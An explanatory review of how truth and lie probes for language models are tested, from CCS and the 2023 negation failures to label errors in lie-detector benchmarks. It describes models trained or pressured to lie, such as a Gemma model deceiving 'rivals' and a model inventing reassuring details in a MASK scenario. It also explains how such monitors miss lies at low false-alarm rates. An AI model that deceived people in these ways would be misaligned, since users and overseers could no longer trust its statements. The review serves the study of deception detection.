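# How truth probes for language models are validated: the checks adopted since 2023 and how well papers follow them

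## What a truth probe is and what a test of one must show

A truth probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activity to predict whether the statement the model is processing is true. Researchers build these probes because language models often state falsehoods fluently and confidently, so readers can tell little from the wording alone. A lie or deception probe is similar, but predicts whether the model's own output is a lie or deceptive. A reliable probe of either kind could monitor a deployed model and raise a warning, or help an auditor decide whether to trust a model's answers about itself.

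In 2023, researchers found that several early probes that had scored well in their authors' own tests failed even on simple sentences, such as those containing "not". Much of the current practice of checking probes stems from those failures.

### From a sentence to a score

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each token as having a running vector, called the residual stream, that each layer reads from and adds its result to. Attention, one part of each layer, moves information from one token's vector to another's. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into probabilities for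 the next token.

An activation is the vector a model computes for one token at the output of one layer. In OPT-6.7b, a Meta model common in the early probe papers, each activation has 4,096 numbers. The model has 32 layers, so a ten-token sentence produces 320 activations, and a probe usually takes only one as input.

The choice of token matters because information in these models passes only from earlier tokens to later ones. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, give the example "The earth is round". The vector at "The" contains nothing about the words after it, while the vector at "round" can draw on the whole sentence. The model therefore cannot represent a judgement about the whole statement before the statement ends.

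Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, tested this idea directly. They gave LLaMA-2-13B a prompt that ended with "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:" and a second prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the statement true. They swapped activations from the Toronto run into the Chicago run one at a time and measured how far each swap pushed the model from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". Swaps at the city name had an effect, as expected, and so did swaps at the end of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. Swaps at the statement's last word and full stop also had an effect, and their probes read the activations in this third group.

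A linear probe turns an activation $x$ into a score by weighting its numbers and adding them up. Logistic regression, a standard way to choose the weights, computes

$$p(x) = \sigma(w \cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

where $w$ holds one weight per number in $x$, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The researcher runs statements with known truth values through the model, saves the activations, and adjusts $w$ and $b$ until $p$ comes out near 1 for the true statements and near 0 for the false ones. The language model itself stays as it was, and the probe has no access to the text. Geometrically, $w$ is a direction in activation space, hence the phrase "truth direction". (Some methods look for such a direction without labels, among them contrast-consistent search, or CCS, which wants a statement and its negation to get probabilities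 that sum to one.)

The mass-mean probe of Marks and Tegmark skips the optimisation. Its direction is the mean activation of the true statements minus the mean of the false ones:

$$\theta = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}, \qquad p(x) = \sigma(\theta \cdot x)$$

with the data centred first, so that no constant is necessary. The two methods can disagree even on clean data. Suppose, to invent a case, that activations have only two numbers, that truth shifts them along (1, 0), and that some unrelated feature, say whether the statement concerns Europe, shifts them along (1, 1). If true and false statements concern Europe equally often, the feature cancels out of the two means and the mass-mean probe returns (1, 0), the real truth direction. Logistic regression drifts towards (1, −1), because scores along that line ignore Europe altogether. That is the better choice for sorting these particular statements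 and the worse guess at how the model encodes truth. For test data of the same kind as the training data, Marks and Tegmark put the tilt back in by using $\Sigma^{-1}\theta$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations around their class means.

### Four ways to count the hits

In an invented example, a probe scores ten statements, four false and six true, by estimating how likely each one is to be false. The false statements score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. The true ones score 0.7, 0.4, 0.25, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. To flag statements as false, the user has to pick a threshold.

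| Threshold | Accuracy | TPR | FPR | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80% | 75% (3 of 4) | 17% (1 of 6) | 0.875 |
| 0.75 | 80% | 50% (2 of 4) | 0% (0 of 6) | 0.875 |

Accuracy is the share of all ten statements that the probe sorts correctly. The true-positive rate (TPR, also called recall) is the share of falsehoods that it flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of true statements that it flags by mistake. For a lie probe, lies replace falsehoods and honest answers replace true statements in these definitions. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen falsehood (the positive class here) scores above a randomly chosen true statement. There are 4 × 6 = 24 such pairs, and the falsehood scores higher in 21 of them, so the AUROC is 21/24, or 0.875. A probe that guesses gets 0.5, and one that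 ranks every pair the wrong way round gets 0.

Both probes in the table have the same accuracy and AUROC, but one misses half the falsehoods and the other flags one in six true statements as false.

### Falsehood, lie and deception

A positive example can be a falsehood, a lie or an act of deception, and it can be one of these without being another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of lying, which is telling someone something you believe is false with the intention that they believe it. An honest mistake is therefore a falsehood but not a lie. A lie can also be true. In a story by Sartre, a prisoner sends his interrogators to the cemetery, convinced that his comrade is hiding elsewhere, and the comrade happens to be there. People can also deceive without lying. For example, a woman who is asked whether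 she has seen her ex-boyfriend this week replies that he has had mononucleosis for two weeks. Her reply is true but leaves out that they had a date the night before.

Work on language models mostly uses this vocabulary without requiring intention. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, count as a lie any false statement that the model believes to be false, and note that the everyday meaning also includes intent to deceive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, focus on the narrower case of strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve some outcome. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, define the model's belief as what it states when acting as its ordinary assistant self. Under their definition, a model told to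 play a flat-earther lies when it stays in character. Marks and Tegmark consider only whether a statement is factually true or false.

The choice changes the labels. Suppose a user asks for a wrong answer and the model replies that Paris is in Egypt. The reply is false, and if the model believes otherwise, it is also a lie under Cooney and colleagues' definition, but it doesn't deceive anyone.

### Four claims about one probe

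A paper that reports a good score for a truth probe may be making any of four claims, and its wording often shifts between them.

| Claim | Content | Kind of check it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Decodability | The activations contain enough information to separate true from false statements | Accuracy or AUROC on examples kept out of training, against chance and shuffled labels |
| Truth-tracking | The probe responds to truth and not to something that merely goes with it | Test data in which truth and its likely correlates come apart |
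| Belief or use | The score reflects what the model believes, or information it acts on | Independent evidence of what the model believes; interventions on the activations |
| Monitoring | The probe catches falsehoods or lies in service at a tolerable cost | TPR at a fixed, low FPR on realistic text, against simpler methods |

Decodability is the easiest to establish, but a high score on the training statements is not enough. A linear probe with 4,096 weights can perfectly separate a few hundred activations even if their labels are assigned at random.

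Truth-tracking is harder because many properties coincide with truth on any dataset a person can label with confidence. Levinstein and Herrmann list some of these properties, such as being true and commonly believed, true and easy to verify online, or true and free of negation. A probe for any of them would have done very well on the data they used.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, built a game in which a probe trained on truth labels goes wrong even though truth is decodable. The prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user who is either an ally or a rival asks for it. Training rewarded a version of Gemma-2-9B for telling allies the truth and rivals the opposite, until it answered falsely on every rival trial in the evaluation. Jayabahu then fitted a truth probe on conversations with allies, where the true bit and the answer the task calls for are always identical, so the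 labels don't determine which of the two the probe detects.

On rival conversations that probe ranked the answers almost entirely backwards, with an AUROC of 0.006, but the truth was still available in the activations. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation reached 1.000 on the same activations, though it had about twice as many training examples and may simply read a retained copy of the input, since the prompt states the bit outright. The first probe's scores also give an AUROC of 0.994 (1 − 0.006) when compared with the answer the task calls for. An AUROC near zero therefore doesn't prove that the model has hidden or discarded the truth.

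Even if a probe tracks truth, the model may not believe or use what the probe extracts. Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate this with a man who forecasts share prices by asking his uncle, who is reliably wrong, and predicting the reverse. The forecasts are accurate and derive entirely from the uncle, but the uncle doesn't believe them or invest by them. In their later *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements for something inside a model to count as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

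Researchers have long worried that any probe, not just a truth probe, may detect information the model doesn't use. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, activations can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, called the disconnect between the probe and the original model a main limitation of the method. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, which should then be tested with interventions.

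*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) gives direct evidence of the gap for truth too, from an experiment on a model that verified facts either truthfully or deceptively. The paper splits the model's activations into separate features and ranks them twice, by their weight in the probe and by how sensitive the model's output is to them. The two rankings overlapped only weakly. Deleting features that ranked high on both flipped the model's answers far more often than deleting the same number that ranked high only by probe weight.

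Monitoring demands less of a probe than the belief claim does in one respect and more in another. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a "weak hope", that lie detectors will be one useful auditing tool among several, from a "strong hope", that they will support confident claims about what a model believes. Under the weak hope, a probe can be useful even if it responds to general misbehaviour instead of lying. But it must work with few false alarms, and a high AUROC does not guarantee this. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in AI agents, a probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the positive cases when the threshold was set for false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when it was set for 1%.

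### The standard before mid-2023

The first probe papers mostly addressed decodability. The most careful test of it was in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023), first posted that April. Azaria and Mitchell wanted to know whether a model has an internal notion of truth that is independent of subject matter. No existing dataset split simple true and false statements by topic, so they made one with 6,084 sentences.

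| Topic | Sentences | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 1,458 | "Oranjestad is a city in Aruba" (true) |
| Companies | 1,200 | "Meta Platforms has headquarters in United States" (true) |
| Animals | 1,008 | "The llama has a diet of herbivore" (true) |
| Chemical elements | 930 | "Indium is in the Lanthanide group" (false) |
| Inventions | 876 | "Grace Hopper invented the COBOL programming language" (true) |
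| Scientific facts | 612 | "Ice sinks in water due to its higher density" (false) |

For five of the topics, they built the sentences from reference tables. Each true sentence used a value from its own row, such as that the atomic number of hydrogen is 1, and each false one used a value from another row, such as that it is 34. For scientific facts, they asked ChatGPT for well-known facts and then for the opposite of each. Two people checked the results, and 48 doubtful items were removed.

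Their probe was a small nonlinear neural network with three hidden layers, but it worked on the same principle. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, repeating this until they had tested it on every topic. At the best of the five model layers they tried, average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for LLaMA2-7b. For LLaMA2-7b, accuracy ranged from 69% on chemical elements to 92% on cities.

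Testing on a held-out topic looked sufficient because a probe that has only learned facts about cities can't use them to classify statements about animals. Azaria and Mitchell argued that the held-out topic forces the classifier to extract the model's "internal belief". They also answered other obvious objections. The same classifier on sentence vectors from BERT, an older and smaller language model, reached 54% accuracy, so the wording alone did not reveal the labels. Showing OPT-6.7b a few labelled examples and asking it for a verdict also reached 54%, and comparing the probabilities of "It is true that X" and "It is false that X" reached 56%.

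They also trained the classifier on shuffled labels. Its accuracy on the training data fell from 86.4% to 62.5%, which they took to mean that it lacks the capacity to memorise. That inference is shaky because the network has over a million weights for roughly 5,000 sentences, and the short training of five passes over the data probably held it back. The results on held-out topics are much better evidence.

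Azaria and Mitchell also tested the probe on sentences that OPT-6.7b wrote itself, and the result deserved more concern than it got. Three people fact-checked the sentences, and 245 were kept. The probe reached 64% accuracy on these at its best layer, or 71% after some of the sentences were used to choose a better threshold. Azaria and Mitchell suggested that the model's sentences were vaguer than those in the dataset, citing a claim about sunshine in Lima that holds only in winter. Alternatively, the probe may have partly learned the dataset's format. The dataset covers six topics, but most of its sentences are short, affirmative and filled in from a template. A feature such as "these two names go together" would carry over from cities to companies about as well as truth would, so testing on a held-out topic cannot show whether the probe relies on such a feature.

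At the end of June 2023, Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the topic test on a larger model, LLaMA 30b. The probes still worked, with accuracies between 69% and 88% on the same six topics, but they failed when the researchers added the word "not" to the sentences.

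## The 2023 failures and the checks they prompted

Levinstein and Herrmann chose negation because it is the simplest way to turn one statement into another. Someone who believes that the earth orbits the sun should reject the claim that it doesn't, so a measure of belief should flip when "not" is added to the sentence. Azaria and Mitchell's dataset contained few negations, so negated statements were also a new kind of input for the probes.

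### Adding "not"

The experiment used LLaMA 30b, a Meta model with 60 layers. Levinstein and Herrmann trained the same kind of network that Azaria and Mitchell had used, taking activations from layers 52, 56 and 60 at the last word of each sentence. They added a seventh topic, with 10,000 sentences about capital cities. For each topic and layer they trained ten probes and kept the most accurate, so the scores on ordinary sentences are probably slightly too high.

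They then wrote negated versions of some of the scientific facts and company statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", and ran two tests. In the first, they trained the probe on affirmative sentences from every topic except the one being tested. In the second, they added the affirmative sentences from the tested topic and the negated sentences from the other negated topic. When they tested the probe on negated facts, for example, its training data included the same facts in affirmative form and 550 negated statements about companies. About half of the negated sentences are true, so random guessing would score about 50%.

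| Layer | Facts | Negated facts, first test | Negated facts, second test | Companies | Negated companies, first test | Negated companies, second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (last) | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% | 72.2% | 55.5% | 56.7% |
| 56 | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% | 76.6% | 46.0% | 62.9% |
| 52 | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% | 74.2% | 43.1% | 59.6% |

On negated facts, the probes in the first test did worse than guessing at every layer. Guessing would give about 50% accuracy, so 37% suggests that the probe often scored the sentence as if the "not" were missing. The extra training raised accuracy only to between 53% and 60%. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned some other feature that correlates with truth in the training sentences but not in sentences that are even slightly more general.

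The second test is weaker evidence than the first. Only about 3% of the training sentences were negated (550 company statements, against some 16,000 affirmative sentences), and a probe can do well on such a mixture while getting most of the negations wrong. Both tests also cover only the last nine layers. A reader of *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, Levinstein and Herrmann's shorter online version of the paper, suggested that the middle layers would have been better because they seem to handle more abstract features.

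### Properties that coincide with truth

Levinstein and Herrmann accept that more negated sentences in the training data would probably produce a better probe. Their deeper objection concerns the labels, and they illustrate it with an image classifier that has to tell cows from camels. If every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand, the classifier may learn to recognise grass, and it will then classify a cow on a beach as a camel.

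For cows, the remedy is to collect photographs from beaches. For truth, the remedy is harder to apply, because researchers can only use statements that they can label with confidence. This excludes "France is hexagonal", and it excludes claims about whether a $15 minimum wage would raise unemployment. Among the statements that remain, Levinstein and Herrmann list eleven properties that could pass for truth:

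| Relation to truth | Properties a probe might detect |
|---|---|
| True, and something more | contains no negation; is in the style of Wikipedia; is easy to verify online; is verifiable; is socially acceptable to assert; is commonly believed |
| True, or something else | appears in textbooks; is believed by most Westerners; is ambiguous |
| No direct reference to truth | is accepted by the scientific community; is believed by some particular person |

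A test on negated sentences addresses the first of these properties but not most of the others. Errors in the labels make the problem worse. The dataset labels "Humans have five senses: sight, smell, hearing, taste, and touch" as true, which is debatable, and on such sentences a probe for common belief would outscore a probe for truth.

### Contrast-consistent search

If labels are the problem, a method that doesn't need them might avoid it. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) had proposed one, CCS, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They had in mind future models that encode facts people can't check, and so can't label. Their idea was that a statement and its negation can't both be true, and that few other features in a model are likely to share this logical structure.

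CCS starts from yes-or-no questions and turns each question $q$ into a contrast pair. For "Are cats mammals?", $x^{+}$ is the question followed by "Yes" and $x^{-}$ is the question followed by "No". The researcher runs both through the model and saves the activations. The two differ in an obvious way that has nothing to do with truth, since one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove this difference, Burns and colleagues subtract from each "Yes" activation the average of all the "Yes" activations, and do the same for "No". They then look for a linear probe $p$ that makes the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all the questions:

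$$L(q) = \left[p(x^{+}) - (1 - p(x^{-}))\right]^2 + \min\{p(x^{+}), p(x^{-})\}^2$$

The first term measures consistency and is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would meet this condition. The second term, for confidence, penalizes such a probe because it is small only if at least one of the two probabilities is close to zero. If a probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No", the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If it gives 0.5 to both, the loss is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

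To answer a question, CCS averages $p(x^{+})$ and $1 - p(x^{-})$ and checks whether the result is above 0.5. But the loss doesn't determine which side of 0.5 means "yes", because a probe with all its answers reversed is just as consistent. Burns and colleagues scored both readings against the correct answers and reported the better one, so the lowest possible accuracy is 50%. They noted that statements joined by "and" could identify the right reading without labels. Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang used this kind of logic to make CCS fully unsupervised in their 2023 workshop paper, *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*.

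CCS looked promising in the original results, averaging 71.2% over ten datasets and five models, against 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions before the prompt, which reduced the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model stayed above 80%. They noted in a footnote that a prefix of correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the model's accuracy may have dropped simply because the text was unfamiliar. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it seemed that CCS can find correct answers when a model gives wrong ones. On GPT-J, the only model they tested that predicts text from left to right, as today's chatbots do, CCS reached about 62%.

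Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt CCS for LLaMA 30b, using simple sentences and their negations as the contrast pairs. The loss was very low, but accuracy ranged from 50% to 57%. They then compared the probes' average outputs for the two kinds of sentence. Roughly half of each kind is true, so a probe that tracks truth should average about 0.5 on both. At the last layer, their probe averaged 0.968 on affirmative sentences and 0.035 on negated ones. At layer 56 the averages were 0.990 and 0.012. These probes had learned to detect the word "not", which gives perfectly consistent and confident answers regardless of whether the sentences are true. The probe at layer 52 had learned something else, with averages of 0.389 and 0.601 and an accuracy of 50.2%.

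The first version of the paper suggested that all the CCS probes had this fault. In the journal version, Levinstein and Herrmann limited the claim to the probes with a hidden layer of 100 neurons and credited Daniel Filan with pointing out that the linear ones couldn't separate affirmative from negated sentences. After the subtraction, both groups of activations have the same mean, so a linear probe's weighted sum has the same average over each group. A nonlinear probe can still use differences in how the groups are spread out. The linear probes still did no better at finding truth. They reached losses of 0.002 to 0.004 with accuracies of 53% to 56%, along directions unrelated to truth. Overfitting is a likely reason, as it is when linear probes fit random labels.

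Levinstein and Herrmann argued that tuning could not fix this, because a probe can be coherent without tracking truth. For example, the probability that a sentence is true and commonly believed and the probability that it is false or not commonly believed also add up to one. This example doesn't quite work against CCS, which compares a sentence with its negation. If few people believe a truth, a probe for "true and commonly believed" would score both the sentence and its negation low, which the loss penalizes. A probe for what most people believe would avoid this penalty. Six months later, a group mostly at Google DeepMind proved a much stronger result.

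### Why a low CCS loss proves so little

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can reach the best possible CCS loss. The proof needs only the formula above. Let $h(q)$ be any rule that assigns 1 or 0 to each question, for example 1 if the question has an even number of letters and 0 if it has an odd number. Now take a probe with these outputs:

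$$p(x^{+}) = h(q), \qquad p(x^{-}) = 1 - h(q)$$

1. The consistency term is $[h - (1 - (1 - h))]^2 = [h - h]^2 = 0$.
2. Since $h$ is either 0 or 1, one of $h$ and $1 - h$ is always 0. The smaller of the two is therefore 0, and so is the confidence term.
3. Both terms are squares and can't be negative, so a total of 0 is the lowest possible loss.
4. The final answer is the average of $p(x^{+})$ and $1 - p(x^{-})$, which is $(h + h)/2 = h$.

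The probe thus answers every question according to its number of letters, and its loss is perfect. "Are cats birds?" has twelve letters, so the answer is yes. (Real probes end in a sigmoid, which never quite reaches 0 or 1, but they can get as close as one likes.)

A second theorem covers probes whose loss isn't perfect. It shows that, under a modified CCS loss, any probe can be changed to give any set of answers without changing its loss. The proof replaces both of the probe's outputs $p$ with $1 - p$ wherever its answer differs from the desired one. This only flips the sign of the expression inside the consistency bracket, so its square stays the same. The original confidence term rewards outputs near 0 but not those near 1, so Farquhar and colleagues used a version that treats the two alike, and the replacement leaves that version unchanged too.

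The theorems prove that such probes exist as mathematical functions, but not that a linear probe can compute them from real activations or that training would find them. A probe trained with CCS probably wouldn't learn to track the number of letters in a question, for example. But the theorems do refute the argument that CCS must find knowledge because its loss describes knowledge. If CCS works, it is because truth happens to be easy to find in the activations, and that needs testing.

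### Banana, Shed and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues tested it by adding features of their own. Besides CCS, they tried two standard ways of finding structure in unlabelled data: principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the data vary most, and k-means, which sorts the data into clusters. They applied both to the difference between the two activations in each contrast pair. They used three language models and repeated each method with 50 random starting points.

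The first experiment tested whether the methods could tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Each prompt contained a review followed by a verdict, "positive" in one half of the contrast pair and "negative" in the other. The researchers then added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the end of the rest. All three methods had classified the reviews well on Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, before this change. Afterward, their accuracy fell to about 50%, and PCA and k-means sorted the prompts by their last word. CCS results depended on the starting point, and a substantial number of the probes predicted "Banana" or "Shed" with 100% accuracy.

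The second experiment replaced the random word with an opinion. The prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then gave her opinion of the review, randomly chosen as positive or negative. All three methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but did poorly at predicting the review's sentiment. A probe trained with labels still worked, so the activations still contained the information about the review, but the unsupervised methods had found a more prominent feature.

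Farquhar and colleagues warn against concluding that the probe had discovered what Alice believes. Each prompt contains both Alice's verdict and the verdict from the contrast pair, and the probe may only have detected whether the two words are the same. That would be enough to recover Alice's opinion for every review.

A third experiment avoided the repeated word. Alice sorted short texts by topic, and the prompt stated that she always gives the wrong answer about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla gave Alice's wrong answers for companies but did relatively well on other topics. PCA and k-means mostly gave the right answers.

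The effects were weaker on T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions. The random words had less effect, Alice's opinion had to be repeated several times to matter, and accuracy stayed high in the anti-capitalist test. Since people mostly use models with this kind of training, the experiments may overstate how easily a distraction misleads a probe in practice. But the researchers knew what the distraction was, and in ordinary data a prominent feature could go unnoticed.

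In their last change to the prompts, Farquhar and colleagues varied the instructions without adding a distraction. They compared three prompts on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. The first simply asked whether an answer was true or false, the second began with instructions to interpret the question literally and avoid common myths, and the third attributed those instructions to a Professor Smith. On Chinchilla, both longer prompts gave better accuracy than the plain one, especially for PCA and k-means, while the other two models showed less of a pattern. The researchers argue that a detector of knowledge shouldn't depend on such instructions. That is debatable, because Burns and colleagues had said that CCS can work only if the model is actively evaluating whether the input is true, and an instruction to be careful might cause it to do so. Either way,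 someone who doesn't know the correct answers has no principled way to choose the prompt.

They also found that CCS and PCA agreed with each other more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would. PCA doesn't use the consistency rule, so the rule may contribute little. The original CCS results also suggest this, since the PCA method averaged 70.1%, about one point below CCS.

Supporters of CCS could answer, as Burns had suggested, that a model would contain only a few features that behave like truth, so researchers could list them all and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that there would be so few. A model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each of those sets of beliefs would be about as consistent as the model's own. Their experiments don't establish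 how many such features there are.

They recommend two sanity checks for future methods. The first is to add a known feature other than knowledge to the prompts. The second is to measure how well the probe predicts that feature, alongside its accuracy on the real question. A probe that scores 50% on film reviews may have found nothing, or it may be predicting Alice's opinion instead, and only its score on the added feature can show which.

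### The reply from cleaner data

Between these two critical papers, in October 2023, Marks and Tegmark gave a more hopeful account. They thought earlier work had used statements that were too confusing, so they built datasets of short, unambiguous ones that the models would almost certainly understand. For statements about cities, they kept only cities with more than 500,000 people and names that no other listed city shared. They also chose the false countries in proportion to how often each country appeared in the true sentences, so that a sentence ending in "China" was no more likely to be true than any other. Following Levinstein and Herrmann, they included negated statements and statements joined by "and" or "or".

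With these data, probes transferred better from one kind of statement to another, especially in the larger LLaMA-2 models and when the training set paired statements with their opposites. Even CCS did about as well as the other methods on the larger models. This is consistent with the theorem, under which CCS can find truth when truth is the most prominent difference between the statements. Marks and Tegmark had removed most of the other differences.

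Model size alone can't explain why Marks and Tegmark succeeded where Levinstein and Herrmann had failed. Marks and Tegmark's probes transferred well on a model with 13 billion parameters, which is smaller than Levinstein and Herrmann's LLaMA 30b, with 33 billion. The two studies also used different data and layers, and Marks and Tegmark read the smaller model at layer 15, far from its output. Their result also doesn't answer the objection about labels. They say that with simple, uncontroversial statements they can't distinguish truth from being commonly believed or verifiable.

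### How the checks spread

Each of these checks began as an experiment or a suggestion in a single paper that other researchers could copy, not as a conference or journal rule. Farquhar and colleagues offered their sanity checks to whoever proposed the next method, and two philosophers, Herrmann and Levinstein, later proposed requirements for belief. Because the checks were optional, a particular paper may not include them.

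The negation check can be traced to an earlier failure because Marks and Tegmark name the paper they were following. The links between other failures and checks are looser. For example, researchers were already intervening on activations for other purposes before Levinstein and Herrmann adopted the philosopher Jacqueline Harding's condition that a model must use a representation.

| Date | Failure or gap | Check that addresses it |
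|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Probes trained on affirmative sentences scored 37% to 41% on negated facts (Levinstein and Herrmann) | Test on negated statements, and on statements with "and" and "or" (Marks and Tegmark, October 2023) |
| June 2023 | Negated company statements in training did little for negated facts (Levinstein and Herrmann) | Train on statements together with their opposites, then test on another topic (Marks and Tegmark, October 2023) |
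| June 2023 | Many properties coincide with truth in data that people can label (Levinstein and Herrmann) | Use text in which truth and a likely correlate, such as probable wording, come apart (Marks and Tegmark, October 2023) |
| June 2023 | Accurate probe outputs need not be anything the model uses (Levinstein and Herrmann) | Change the activations along the probe's direction and see whether the model's answer changes (Marks and Tegmark, October 2023) |
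| June 2023 | CCS reached a low loss with 50% to 57% accuracy (Levinstein and Herrmann) | Compare the probe's average output on affirmative and negated sentences (same paper) |
| December 2023 | Unsupervised probes predicted a random word or Alice's opinion (Farquhar and colleagues) | Insert a known distraction and measure how well the probe predicts it (same paper) |
| December 2023 | Accuracy on TruthfulQA changed with the wording of the prompt (Farquhar and colleagues) | Repeat the test with several reasonable prompts (same paper) |
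| December 2023 | CCS and PCA gave similar answers (Farquhar and colleagues) | Run simpler methods and an untrained probe on the same activations (same paper) |

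## Checking the labels and what the model believes

All of these checks compare a probe's output with a label, and when the label is wrong, a correct output counts as an error. Validation therefore starts with the labels, in four steps:

1. Choose statements that are clearly true or clearly false.
2. Check the labels, and remove items with a wrong answer or several right ones.
3. Ask the tested model about each item under a neutral prompt, and keep only the items it answers correctly and consistently.
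4. For a lie probe, show that the model still holds its belief at the moment when it says the opposite.

Choosing and checking statements takes only care and time, but showing what a model believes while it lies is much harder. Researchers disagree about the extent to which existing test sets can be used to show this.

### Errors in the answer key

Liars' Bench, a collection of tests for lie detectors that Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues published in 2025, shows how bad labels can get. One of its tests, Harm Pressure Choice, uses multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a benchmark of knowledge that could help someone build weapons. The model is given each question in several harmless phrasings and then in one that suggests a correct answer would do harm. If it answers correctly for the harmless phrasings but incorrectly for the last one, the test labels the incorrect answer a lie.

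Cooney and colleagues audited the WMDP questions with a "helpful-only" model, which doesn't refuse dangerous requests. It flagged 20% of the questions as having the wrong option marked correct, 8% as having several defensible options, and 2% as having no correct option. Manual spot checks suggested a similar error rate. The researchers then used the same model to check the test's samples from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The auditing model's assessments differed from the answer key for 34% of the samples labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled as honest.

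The lies probably came out worse because a model may switch between options for reasons unrelated to harm when the key is wrong or two options are defensible, and the test records the switch as a lie. This could greatly distort a probe's score. If every disputed label were the wrong way round, a perfect detector would flag only 66% of the supposed lies and pass only 87% of the supposedly honest answers, for a balanced accuracy (the mean of those two rates) of 76.5%. The real effect is probably smaller, because the auditing model also makes mistakes and a doubtful key doesn't always reverse the label. Cooney and colleagues say they are uncertain how much it matters. The design can evidently produce decent labels, since their audit of another group's version of the test flagged only one label as plainly wrong, which they judged correct, and 15 questions as possibly ambiguous.

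A label can also be correct about one proposition but miss a lie elsewhere in the response. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) puts models under pressure to lie in 1,500 scenarios and labels each response by whether it contradicts the model's belief about one chosen proposition. In a scenario that Smith and colleagues examined, a visitor asks whether the staff of a church know of any rodents there. The model admits that they do, then invents reassuring details, such as that the animals stay well away from the sanctuary and that the church has brought in professionals. MASK labels this response honest because the proposition was only about what the staff knew. A probe that correctly flagged the response as deceptive would therefore be scored as giving a false positive.

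Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, and these labels agreed with their automatic labels 86.4% of the time. They built MASK to compare how often different models lie, and label errors matter less for that purpose than for judging a detector on individual responses.

Human review catches some of these problems. von Klinski and colleagues used a language model to check that each response clearly agreed or disagreed with the facts, and then one of the researchers read every question that passed. This review and some rebalancing of yes and no answers cut the set from 1,630 questions to 1,486.

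### Finding out what the model knows

A model may be wrong about facts that are labeled correctly. If it has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a lie probe should not flag it for saying so. For a truth probe, the same item adds noise, because no probe can extract knowledge the model lacks. Researchers address both problems by questioning the model first and filtering items based on its answers, but some filters are stricter than others.

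| Test set | What the researchers ask the model | What they keep |
|---|---|---|
| Varied Deception (Cooney and colleagues) | Each trivia question under a neutral prompt | Questions the model answers correctly |
| Anti-factual personas (von Klinski and colleagues) | Each yes-or-no question five times, as a helpful assistant | Questions on which the answers match the facts |
| Harm Pressure Choice (Liars' Bench) | Each multiple-choice question in several harmless phrasings | Questions the model answers correctly in those phrasings |
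| MASK (Ren and colleagues) | Three neutral questions, plus two indirect ones if the proposition is yes-or-no | Consistent answers, whether true or false |

Repeating a question helps most when the answer is yes or no. A model that guesses will be right half the time, but it will get five right in a row only once in 32 attempts on average. A model that is right 80% of the time will get all five right with probability $0.8^5$, or about 33%. Von Klinski and colleagues use five samples to establish the model's "default belief", which removes most guesses and many shaky beliefs if all five answers have to be right. They sample at temperature 1, where the model picks each token at random according to its own probabilities. At temperature 0 it would always pick the most likely token, and the five answers would be practically identical. The single question in Varied Deception is a stricter check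 than it looks, because trivia questions are open-ended and hard to answer correctly by luck.

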